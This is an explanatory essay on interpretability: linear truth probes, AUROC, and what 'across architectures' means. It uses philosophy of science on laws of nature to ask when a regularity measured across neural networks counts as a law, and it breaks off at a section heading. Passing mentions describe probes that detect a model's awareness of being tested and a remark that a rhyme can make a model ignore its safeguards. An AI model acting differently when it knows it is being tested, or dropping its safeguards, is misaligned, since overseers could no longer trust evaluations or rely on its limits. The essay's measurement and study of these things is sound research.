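# When a regularity measured across neural networks deserves to be called a law

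## What is measured inside a network, and what counts as a different network

Interpretability research examines the inside of trained neural networks to find out what they have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it produces an answer, and anyone with a copy of the network can record every list. Some researchers study a single network in depth. Others take the same measurement in several, and a few of them report that their result holds "across architectures" or follows a law. The value of such a report depends on what the measurement means in one network and on how different the networks were.

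### From a sentence to a vector

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A series of layers then revises these lists, with each layer working on the output of the one before. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a comparison of four open models.

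In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can take something from the noun to which "it" refers. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing list and leave the rest of it in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

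$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and each other term is what one part of one layer added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, including those in the residual stream.

### Linear probes

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines whether the activations of 14 models distinguish true statements from false ones, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The study feeds each sentence to the model and records the residual stream at the last token, where the sentence is complete. This gives one vector $h$ per sentence and layer.

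A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this vector into a score by a weighted sum, $s = w \cdot h + b$, with one weight for each entry of $h$. Training the probe means choosing the weights so that true statements score high and false ones low. The usual method is logistic regression, which also converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. A cruder method sets $w$ to the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. Neither method changes the language model's own weights. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares both with a small neural network at the same layer, on the reasoning that clearly better performance from the small network would mean that a weighted sum misses part of the signal.

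The score has to come from sentences that were not used in training. With 4,096 weights to set and a few hundred sentences to sort, some choice of weights will almost always sort the training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. So researchers split the sentences into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Vicidomini keeps the two sentences of a pair in the same part, because otherwise information about their shared topic would leak from training into the test. He also chooses the layer using only the training parts, because among dozens of layers, one will look good by luck.

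### AUROC, and what it leaves out

The usual summary of a probe's held-out scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here a true statement) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance-level ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement at 0.9 scores higher than all three false ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than the false ones at 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

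AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six are divided by ten, it is still 0.78, although the statement that scored 0.9 now scores 0.09. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, nine in ten of the statements that score 0.9 are true. It also doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. With the original scores, treating everything above 0.5 as true gets four of the six verdicts right, and a threshold of 0.35 gets five right. After the division by ten, a threshold of 0.5 rejects every statement and gets three right. Anyone who uses a probe as a lie detector has to pick a threshold, so it helps that *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports its probes' accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 separately from their AUROC.

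A probe's high AUROC does not show that the model uses the information the probe picks up, a point that Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, traces through several earlier critiques of probing. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gives an example: on the same factual claims, a held-out linear probe on Gemma-27B reaches 0.928, while the model's answers reach 0.860. Some of the information that distinguishes true claims from false ones is present in the activations but does not appear in the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds a wider gap. In six models, a probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones with a peak AUROC above 0.70, but its score on each prompt hardly correlates with a judge's rating of how far the model voices any awareness of a test (absolute rank correlation below 0.19). To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to push the activations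 along it and see whether the output changes.

### Five ways in which networks differ

Architecture is the kind of computation a network performs. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba carries a running summary that it updates at each token. Configuration is the set of numerical choices within an architecture, such as the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the number of attention heads (parallel units within an attention part). A model family is a set of models that one developer releases with a shared design, data and training recipe, usually in several sizes. A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights, and a single training run can produce many. The random seed determines a run's initial weights and, often, the order of its training data.

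Papers regularly conflate these. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the layers, heads and MLP widths of six models under the heading "Model architectures", but all six are transformers, so the list gives configurations. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-32B, come from different developers but have the same values for all three (64 layers, 40 heads and an MLP width of 27,648). Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B belong to different families, but the table in *How Far Can You Steer?* gives them identical depth, width and head counts. Even *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), which is unusually careful about what a finding in one model justifies concluding about others, refers to four sizes of one family as "four model architectures".

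The phrase "across architectures" causes the same confusion, because some papers use it to compare model families that are all transformers. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses "Cross-Architectural" in its title to refer to one Llama and one Gemma model, both transformers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a "cross-architecture replication" on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses nearly the same three models and more accurately calls them three model families.

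*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* finds that when a model's own output step is applied to its intermediate layers, the right answer is absent from most of them and appears sharply near the end. This holds in transformers and also in Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, neither of which uses standard attention. The paper's second finding, that this readout predicts where an intervention will work, has been supported only in transformers. So far, then, only the first finding can be called cross-architecture.

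If a pattern appears in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, their shared transformer design may be its cause, and evidence from these three models alone can't rule that out. Developers also borrow from each other. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), DeepSeek-LLM-7B follows the same decoder design as Meta's LLaMA, including its activation function and its scheme for encoding word order. Models within a family can be even more closely related. According to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the result to imitate larger Llama models, so the two hardly count as separate observations.

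Even checkpoints of the same model can give substantially different measurements. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the best probe score over all layers for the base version of each model and for the version that its developer trained further to follow instructions. The AUROC rises from 0.595 to 0.718 for Llama 3.1 8B but falls from 0.757 to 0.696 for Llama 3.2 3B. A report that gives only the model's name therefore omits a difference that can raise or lower the score.

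The random seed also matters. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-2 models from five random initialisations, and Trott examines nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same dataset. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from two different seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation, so their feature directions match only after one model's whole space is rotated. This is a good reason to train a fresh probe for every model. It also means that a probing result which "holds in ten models" is normally a result about ten different sets of weights from one training recipe.

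*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. The researchers broke each model's activations into thousands of features using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that represent each activation vector with a few features from a large set. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.681.

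That figure is hard to judge on its own, because switching from Pythia to Mamba changes the initialisation as well as the architecture. Repeating the search between two Pythia models with different seeds gave 0.725, and comparing two autoencoders on the same model gave 0.806. At least for these two small models and this measure, most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 therefore comes from the seed and the measuring tool, and the change of architecture adds about 0.04.

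### Why anyone expects results to carry over

This expectation is called the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave its best-known statement in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some recognisable property of the input, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges at a particular angle, which they found in four image-recognition networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They marked the claim as speculative and described their evidence as anecdotal.

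They argued that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. To test these, they trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups. The simplest example is adding hours on a clock. A network can represent each hour as a rotation, multiply two rotations, and read the sum off the result. The networks consistently learned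 the general version of this algorithm, but the rotations they used, the number of rotations, and the order in which they learned them varied with the random seed. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Later work has not overturned that verdict. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) repeats it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines networks that had seemed to learn unrelated circuits for the same addition task and finds that they share a geometry under certain conditions. It concludes that universality may be true after all, but does not show that it is. Barez and Wu's survey (2026) still finds the strong form less well supported, in part because it rests on similarity measures that recent studies found fragile.

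A claim about probe scores is weaker than either form. It requires that some weighted sum of activations in each model separates true statements from false ones, but not that the models share the circuits behind it. Even so, linearity can't be taken for granted. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that models represent concepts as directions as a useful approximation in some settings, and expressly decline to call it a universal law.

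### A running example

A hypothetical candidate law is that a linear probe for truth reaches AUROC 0.8 in every language model with more than one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is a threshold law because it claims that a score reaches a stated value in every model of a stated kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports held-out AUROC for probes that detect correct answers, in eight models on four question-answering datasets. This tests the law only approximately, because the probes work from eight combinations of the activations and the correctness of an answer is not quite the same as the truth of a statement.

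Five of the eight models have more than a billion parameters, and nineteen of their twenty scores exceed 0.8. Only two of the twelve scores from the three smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, do. The one lower score among the larger models is Llama-3.2-1B's 0.786 on the dataset CSQA; the same model scores 0.933 on FEVER. The law's wording leaves open whether a model must exceed 0.8 on every dataset or on at least one, so it is unclear whether the CSQA score refutes it.

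## What separates a law from a true generalisation

Suppose a researcher repairs the truth-probe law by tying it to a single dataset, and suppose the repaired version is true: in every language model with more than a billion parameters that anyone ever trains, the probe reaches 0.8. That would be a generalisation without exceptions. Most philosophers who have written about laws of nature would say that it might still not be a law, and they often explain why with two sentences about metal:

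- No sphere of gold is a mile or more across.
- No sphere of uranium is a mile or more across.

The statements "all gold spheres are less than a mile wide" and "all uranium spheres are less than a mile wide" are presumably both true of the whole universe, past and future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains that uranium's critical mass guarantees that no uranium sphere will ever be that large. Nothing rules out a gold sphere of that size, but none exists. The gold statement is therefore an accidental generalisation, while the uranium statement is a law or, as Beatty (1995) prefers to put it in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, an instance of a more general law. Philosophers call a statement lawlike when it would be a law if it were true.

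The truth-probe law could be true in either way. Perhaps only a few companies can afford to train large models, they all use web text full of factual claims, and nobody ever pays to train a billion-parameter model on text without such claims. The law would then be like the gold sentence. Or perhaps a network of that size can't predict text well without separating true statements from false ones in a form that a weighted sum can detect, which would make the law like the uranium sentence. The AUROC scores could be identical in both cases.

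Wording doesn't separate laws from true generalisations either. The gold sentence isn't a law even though it mentions no particular place, while Galileo's law of free fall is about bodies near the Earth. Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, imagines a garden belonging to a man called Smith, in which all the fruit are apples. If Smith's name is replaced with a description so detailed that only his garden fits it, the generalisation about his fruit has the general form of a law but still isn't one. A description can single out a neural network in the same way. Depth and width alone fit both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but a description with a few more details would fit only Llama.

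### Regularities plus something else

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see one movement and then another, but no connection that forces the second to follow. On the regularity view that grew out of this argument, laws only describe uniformities in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* contrasts this with the necessitarian view, on which laws govern what happens. The regularity view is attractive because it requires only what we can observe. On its simplest version, though, the gold sentence counts as a law, and a complete census of models would be enough to make the truth-probe law count as one too.

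Defenders of the view therefore add a condition. Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, sums up their strategy as "law = universal truth + X" and lists their proposals for X: strong confirmation, wide acceptance, the power to explain, a place in a larger deductive system, and use in prediction. He objects that confirmation and acceptance change over time, whereas the laws of nature were presumably the same a thousand years ago.

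He also shows why being true isn't enough to make a generalisation a law. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If all diamonds, and nothing else, came from a rock called kimberlite, then everything mined in kimberlite would also have that index, but this need not be a law. The same problem arises with model size. Suppose every model with more than a billion parameters was also trained on more than ten billion tokens, and no smaller model was. Then anything true of the larger models is also true of the models trained on more than ten billion tokens, and we can't tell from the scores whether the law should refer to size or to training data.

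Dretske concedes that a suitable X can handle the diamonds, since people may have good evidence for one description and none for the other. He mainly objects that no X lets us infer what would happen in cases that don't arise. Even if all dogs born at sea have been and will be cocker spaniels, it doesn't follow that dachshunds would have cocker spaniel puppies on a ship, and better evidence for the generalisation would not change this. People using a candidate law in interpretability face the same kind of question, since they want to know what the probe would score in a model that nobody has trained yet.

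Nelson Goodman argued that we call a sentence a law because we use it to make predictions, and that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to expect that the next piece will too, whereas finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to expect that the next man is.

Dretske illustrates the contrast with a fair coin. Before ten tosses, the probability that all ten will land heads is 1 in 1,024. After nine heads it is 1 in 2, so the nine tosses have in a sense supported the generalisation that all ten land heads. But they did so only by removing nine chances for it to fail. They gave no information about the tenth toss, which had a 1 in 2 probability of landing heads from the start.

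Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argued against Goodman using his own example of men in a room who are third sons. If you ask fifty of the hundred men in a room and all fifty are third sons, you can reasonably begin to expect that the next man is one too, although nobody would call the generalisation a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers conclude that almost any generalisation can gain support from its instances, given suitable background beliefs. Dretske's answer to such cases is that the instances support the generalisation indirectly, by supporting another hypothesis, for instance that the men are there for a meeting of third sons. He compares two samples of 24 red marbles from an urn. The sample drawn at random is evidence that the remaining marbles are red, but the one picked out by someone with unknown motives is not.

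When a probe scores above 0.8 in five models, the score we should expect in a sixth depends on why the five scored that high and how they were chosen. Researchers mostly probe models that they can download and fit on their hardware, so their samples are closer to hand-picked than random. Goodman's test requires a reason, independent of the scores, to expect one model to resemble another.

### The best system

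David Lewis kept Hume's starting point and looked for what separates a law from a true generalisation in the way that truths fit together. True statements can be organised into many different deductive systems, each made up of some axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is strong if it implies a lot and simple if its axioms are few and short. There is a trade-off between the two, since listing every fact as an axiom gives a very strong system with no simplicity. For Lewis, the laws are the statements that belong to every true system with the best combination of strength and simplicity. The limit on uranium spheres plausibly follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium, so it can be included without its own axiom. The limit on gold spheres would need a separate axiom and would add almost no strength.

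One objection is that simplicity depends on human interests and on the choice of language. Lewis replied that, if we are lucky, one system will be so much better than the others that it ranks first under any reasonable standard. It is harder to answer the objection that the best system could include facts that aren't laws. The planets all orbit in roughly the same plane, and a system could include this informative fact with little added complexity. But the fact results from how the solar system began, and most people would not call it a law.

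The truth-probe law makes a poor axiom on Lewis's account because it contains two arbitrary numbers, 0.8 and one billion, and implies only a yes or no for each model. A curve law that gave the score as a function of size would be only slightly more complex, and it would imply the threshold and much else. A threshold law can therefore at best be a theorem, like the limit on uranium spheres, but it lacks a more general statement from which it would follow.

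### Necessitation

Dretske, Tooley and David Armstrong held that a law describes a relation between properties, rather than the things that have them. Armstrong wrote $N(F,G)$ for the claim that being $F$ necessitates being $G$. This relation could have failed to hold, but if it holds, anything that is $F$ must be $G$.

Dretske illustrates this with the American constitution, which requires the president to consult Congress on certain matters. The requirement attaches to the office, so it would apply to a woman who never becomes president if she had become president. A list of instructions to the actual presidents would leave her out. Similarly, a law linking size to readable truth would cover models that nobody ever trains. Tooley took this further with an imaginary world of ten kinds of particle, which can meet in 55 kinds of pairing. Physicists there have found a separate law for each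 of 54 pairings, but the particles in the last pairing never meet. Some law still seems to cover that pairing, although nothing any particle ever does could show which law it is.

Lewis objected that the relation $N$ can't force $F$s to be $G$ merely because Armstrong calls it necessitation, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". Armstrong answered that $N$ is ordinary causation, holding between types of thing instead of single events. Dretske admitted that he had no proof that "must" follows from a relation between properties, and offered the constitution as an analogy.

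On this account, whether the truth-probe law is really a law depends on whether being a large language model brings about linear readability. A perfect record of scores wouldn't settle that, but a mechanism would help. For example, attention and MLP parts begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so if a network's later computation depends on whether a statement is true, there may be pressure to store that information in a form a weighted sum can read. Showing that this pressure exists and becomes decisive at around a billion parameters would support the law in the way that critical mass supports the uranium sentence.

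### Laws with exceptions

Nancy Cartwright doubts that even physics has laws that are both exceptionless and explanatory. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as $F = Gmm'/r^2$. If the bodies also carry electric charge, the force between them is different. If the law is restricted to bodies on which only gravity acts, it applies to almost nothing. Cartwright concludes that the true laws describe causal powers, such as the power of masses to attract, rather than how bodies actually behave. John Earman and John Roberts reply that Newton's formula gives only the gravitational part of the force, and does so without exception, but Cartwright denies that such a part exists.

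Outside fundamental physics, scientists usually accept that laws have exceptions and attach a ceteris paribus clause, meaning "other things being equal". For instance, a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends. Marc Lange, who gave this example, warned that if nobody can list the other things, the law may only mean that the bar lengthens in proportion provided that it does so. Earman and Roberts answer that one condition is enough here, that no external stress acts on the bar.

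A case can also look like an exception to a law when the law doesn't cover it. For example, a parachutist doesn't refute the law of free fall, because that law covers only bodies on which no force but gravity acts. Sober (1997) takes this example from Martin Carrier in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*.

The truth-probe law needs such conditions. No probe would find truth in a two-billion-parameter model trained on random characters, but nobody would consider that a serious objection to the law. A clause such as "in normally trained models" would exclude this case, but it is empty if normal training means whatever training gets the probe to 0.8. Similarly, a researcher may excuse Llama-3.2-1B's low score on CSQA on the ground that CSQA is unsuitable for testing truth probes, as long as the standard of suitability does not refer to the score.

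James Woodward doesn't require explanatory generalisations to be universal. He requires them to be invariant under intervention, which means they continue to hold when someone changes one quantity from outside in a way that can affect the other only through that change. Low barometer readings accompany storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight someone hangs on it until it deforms, and Woodward doesn't count the failure beyond that point against the relation within its range.

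This removes a difficulty about accidental generalisations. *Laws, Scientific*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of the relation between a car's pedal position and its top speed. The relation is an accident of one engine, yet it shows how fast the car would have gone with the pedal in another position, and test drives seem to confirm it. An account on which only laws have both features has trouble with this example. Woodward can say that the relation is invariant when the driver moves the pedal but not when a mechanic changes the engine. Critics reply that an intervention is a kind of cause, so he explains causation by causation. He accepts that he isn't reducing causation to something else, but says that one can identify an intervention without already knowing whether the two quantities are causally related.

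On this account, testing the truth-probe law requires comparing models of different sizes that share the same training data and recipe. *The Confidence Manifold* doesn't provide this comparison, because its small models are all versions of GPT-2, and their low scores may be due as much to GPT-2's training data or age as to its size.

### Products of evolution and products of training

Beatty has an argument that may count against laws about trained networks in particular. He begins from Stephen Jay Gould's image of evolution as a videotape that would end differently each time someone replayed it. His evolutionary contingency thesis is that some generalisations about the living world are just mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from these given initial conditions, and all the others are distinctively biological and describe contingent outcomes of evolution. Since a law has to be more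 than contingently true, he concludes that biology has no laws of its own. If the same argument applied to training, no distinctive generalisation about trained networks would be a law either.

Beatty's division into two groups carries over easily to neural networks. He argues that it depends partly on wording. The Krebs cycle is a series of eight reactions by which cells process carbohydrates. The statement that these reactions occur at certain temperatures when certain enzymes are present is chemistry. The statement that organisms that use oxygen have the cycle is biology, because it depends on their genes. Likewise, in every transformer, trained or not, the state of the residual stream is the running sum of what the layers add. Even the statement that one particular set of weights, given these sentences and this probe, yields an AUROC of 0.933 is a fact about a calculation. The statement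 that models with more than a billion parameters reach 0.8 belongs to the other group, because its truth depends on what training does.

Another premise is that the distinctive generalisations are outcomes of the process. Beatty's boldest example is Mendel's first law, according to which half of an organism's sex cells carry one gene of each pair and half carry the other. Genes influence this ratio, and some bias it, so the even split needs an evolutionary explanation like any other trait. The biologist Max Delbrück compared natural selection to a professor's overly faithful assistant, who throws away data that conflict with the professor's theory. Training also discards exceptions, in two ways. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, removes weights that predict badly, and developers withhold models that turn out badly. Neither process selects for a probe's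 AUROC, so linear readability would have to be a by-product of something they do select for. Whether it results from training at all also remains open until someone runs the same probe on an untrained network.

A generalisation can be contingent in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the conditions behind it may change, so evolution may later make a common trait rare. Some bacteria already bypass two steps of the Krebs cycle. Regularities across neural networks are clearly contingent in this sense, since training conditions change every year. Instruction training lowered the best probe score for test awareness in Llama 3.2 3B, and a developer could presumably train a model to make truth harder to read.

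In the strong sense of contingency, the same starting point and the same pressures can lead to different outcomes. Beatty gives two reasons: mutations arise by chance, and a problem often has several equally good solutions. Darwin's orchids were all under pressure to get insects to carry their pollen, and different species evolved lures and traps from different parts of the flower. In neural networks, random seeds introduce chance into training, and the small networks studied by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda used varying rotations, which shows that several solutions exist.

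But the argument is weaker against claims about outcomes that can be reached in different ways. Every orchid lineage arrived at cross-fertilisation, though no two got there in the same way. A claim about a particular circuit is like a claim about a particular petal. The truth-probe law may be closer to a claim about cross-fertilisation, because it requires only that some weighted sum distinguish true statements from false ones, and the direction and circuits can differ between models. Beatty's strong contingency threatens the law only if a network can predict text equally well while storing truth in a form that no weighted sum can recover, which nobody has shown to be impossible.

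A later article, *Replaying Life's Tape*, distinguishes two meanings of "contingent". An outcome can be unpredictable from its starting point, or it can depend on what came before. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere on the rim, so its final position doesn't depend on where it started. Training could likewise end with readable truth whatever the initial weights, and still depend heavily on the data. Unlike evolution, training can be rerun, at least for models small enough to train several times.

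### Replies to the contingency thesis

The last premise, that a law can't be contingent, has drawn the most criticism. Sober writes Beatty's claim as follows, where $I$ stands for the historical conditions that made a rule true:

$$I \rightarrow (\text{if } P \text{ then } Q)$$

Although the rule in brackets is contingent on $I$, the whole statement, "if $I$ obtains at one time, the rule will hold afterwards", need not be contingent on anything. If evolution caused the rule, we should expect some general statement of this kind to be true. For networks, the statement might be that if developers train a transformer of a particular size on text with certain properties until its error falls to a particular level, a truth probe will reach 0.8.

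Beatty had anticipated the move. He argued that if $I$ contains only the pressures that favour a trait, exceptions will return, because evolution can respond to the same pressure in different ways. Warm-blooded animals in cold climates tend to be larger than their relatives elsewhere, which helps them keep their heat, but some species grow thicker fur or burrow instead. If $I$ also contains all the genes and every chemical step from gene to trait, the exceptions disappear, but the generalisation then belongs to chemistry rather than biology. The dilemma is even sharper for training. If $I$ specifies the data, their order, the code and the seed, the result follows by calculation, and the "law" covers only one run. A useful candidate law therefore has to specify more than a loose description of training but less than a complete one.

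Other critics look for laws at such a middle level. *Laws of biological design*, a direct reply to Beatty, points to the shells of spherical viruses, which consist of $60T$ protein units, where $T = h^2 + hk + k^2$ for whole numbers $h$ and $k$. A shell can have 180 or 240 units, for example, but not 300. Evolution need not have produced spherical viruses, but given that it did, their shells must follow the formula. Franklin-Hall (2018), in *Pregnancy and the Possibility of Biological Laws*, finds generalisations that appear to hold, with exceptions, across the lineages of a trait that has evolved separately as many as 140 times. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argues that biology has laws, including statistical ones in evolutionary theory. A statistical law about truth probes would give the proportion of models that reach 0.8, so a single failure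 would not refute it.

Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, thinks both sides are trying to answer a bad question. Physical laws are contingent too. Fourier's law of heat conduction depends on the universe not having reached a uniform temperature, a condition that was arguably fixed in the first minutes after the universe began and is very unlikely to change. Mendel's law depends on many interrelated conditions that change easily, and small changes in them can have large effects. Sober uses the single letter $I$ for both kinds of condition, which obscures this difference. Mitchell proposes replacing the line between laws and accidents with differences of degree, mainly in how stable the conditions are and how strongly they determine the outcome.

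The truth-probe law would probably do poorly on stability, since it depends on what a few companies choose to train on. Repeated training runs could measure how strongly those choices determine the score. Mitchell sets no point at which a generalisation becomes a law. She wants to replace the question of what to call a law with the question of what each generalisation is good for. Her approach is more useful for deciding how far to rely on a probe than for deciding whether to put "law" in a paper's title.

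Beatty accepts that some regularities are more contingent than others. One of his examples is the genetic code, which Francis Crick called a frozen accident. It may have arisen by chance, but almost any change to it now would damage many proteins at once and kill the cell. Transformer design has also become entrenched, because developers copy one another's choices, but it is much easier to change. A laboratory that trains a state-space model instead risks only money.

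### The physicist's and the biologist's view of interpretability

Interpretability researchers have a similar disagreement about what to look for. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* describes the dominant approach as biological, in that researchers take a model apart into features and circuits and catalogue what they find, sometimes millions of features. Its author wants more researchers to work like physicists, looking for a few principles that hold in all models, as thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. As early evidence, the essay cites studies in which different networks followed similar paths during training and in which a linear map could align one network's representations with another's. Some of this evidence relies on similarity measures that Barez and Wu's survey treats with caution.

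A commenter on the essay objects that much of modern physics concerns abrupt transitions, and that some work in biology already uses the methods of statistical physics. The commenter also makes a more serious point about safety, that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safeguards, a single quantity averaged over millions of parameters will miss exactly the event that matters. The author replies that the contrast is only an analogy and that both approaches are useful.

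*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as giving causal explanations that trace how a network gets from input to output step by step, and contrasts these with nomological explanations, which appeal to general laws. By this definition, even a true and well-supported truth-probe law would not be a mechanistic explanation of why any particular model's probe scores 0.9. Dretske would agree if the law is merely a true generalisation, since the fact that all models show a pattern does not explain why a particular one does.

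Beatty's picture of biology suggests a position between the two camps. He observes that biologists often argue about how much of a domain a theory covers, such as how many organisms use the Krebs cycle or how many gene pairs split evenly, rather than whether it is the one correct theory. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, similarly describes biology as an exploration of contingent regularities. An interpretability researcher in this tradition would ask which models a truth probe works in, and would expect it to work in some but not all.

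### Where the choice of account matters

All these accounts except the bare regularity view require a law to be more than true in every case so far, because people use laws to predict cases they haven't measured. None of them excludes a generalisation just because it is about things people made. The accounts begin to disagree when one asks why a generalisation about models is true.

Suppose the truth-probe law has no exceptions because every large model learns from the same web. Lewis's account might then count it as a law, or as a consequence of one, just as it risks counting the planets' shared orbital plane. Dretske would not call it a law, because training on the web, rather than model size, makes truth readable. Woodward would drop size and keep the relation between data and score, if that relation still holds when the data change. Mitchell would consider the generalisation as dependable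 as the practice of training on the web.

Suppose the law holds only in transformers trained to predict text. Anyone who requires laws to be universal would reject it as stated. Sober would keep it by moving those conditions into its antecedent. Woodward and Mitchell would accept the restricted scope and ask how well the relation holds within it.

Such disagreements about gold spheres can continue indefinitely, because nobody is going to build one a mile wide. But a laboratory can train a large model on text that contains no factual claims. If the probe then scores 0.6, the original generalisation is false on any account of laws.

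## Stating a candidate law so that it can fail

Under the truth-probe law, truth probes have an AUROC of 0.8 in every language model with more than one billion parameters. The law doesn't specify the datasets, and newer data show that this is one of several gaps.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two kinds of truth probe on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their statements come in pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer. The other probe, CC++, takes a weighted sum over all layers at every token and scores the text by the highest smoothed value of that sum.

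With a million labelled statements, CC++ reaches 0.82 even on the smallest model, so all seven models pass and the one-billion-parameter limit makes no difference. With 1,000 labels, only the 72B model passes, and the law fails in five of the six models it covers. With a million labels and the last-token probe, the smallest model reaches only about 0.74, so the limit excludes a model that would fail. The models and the type of statement are the same in all three cases, so whether the law holds depends on the kind of probe and the number of labels, which the law doesn't specify.

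### The parts of a complete statement

A candidate law can fail only if its author has specified beforehand which results would count as failures. This takes seven decisions, which the table shows for the truth-probe law.

| Part | The truth-probe law, written out |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AUROC on 36,000 held-out statements from one named dataset, averaged over three random draws of training statements |
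| Measuring procedure | Logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token, with 100,000 training statements and the layer chosen on those statements only |
| Scope | Transformer language models with 1 to 100 billion parameters that have completed pre-training on general text and had no further training |
| Quantifier | Every such model |
| Threshold or function | At least 0.80 |
| Tolerance | 0.01 |
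| Counterexample | One model in scope that averages below 0.79, and does so again with new training statements |

This version may well be false, but anyone with the dataset can now find out.

The scope of a candidate law is the easiest part to adjust after the results are in. Wu and Wei also probed checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3 7B. The last-token probe reaches 0.71 after 10,000 training steps and 0.85 at the end of the first stage of pre-training. Both checkpoints are language models with seven billion parameters, so the earlier one is a counterexample under the original wording. The words "completed pre-training" exclude it, and anyone can check whether a model meets that condition without running a probe.

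A law that "holds across model families" could be about every model, most models, or the average across models, and which one it is determines how much a single counterexample matters. One failure refutes a law about every model. Testing a law about most models requires counting them, which means deciding whether seven sizes of Qwen2.5 are seven cases or one. A law about averages is the weakest, because the average score can rise with size while the scores in one family fall.

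A law needs some tolerance because repeated measurements differ slightly, but a generous tolerance can make the law almost impossible to refute. The same tolerance can also be strict for some predicted scores and lax for others. A tolerance of 0.02 is fairly strict for a probe that should score 0.70, but for one that should score 0.98, it lets the error double from 0.02 to 0.04.

### Threshold, curve and ordering laws

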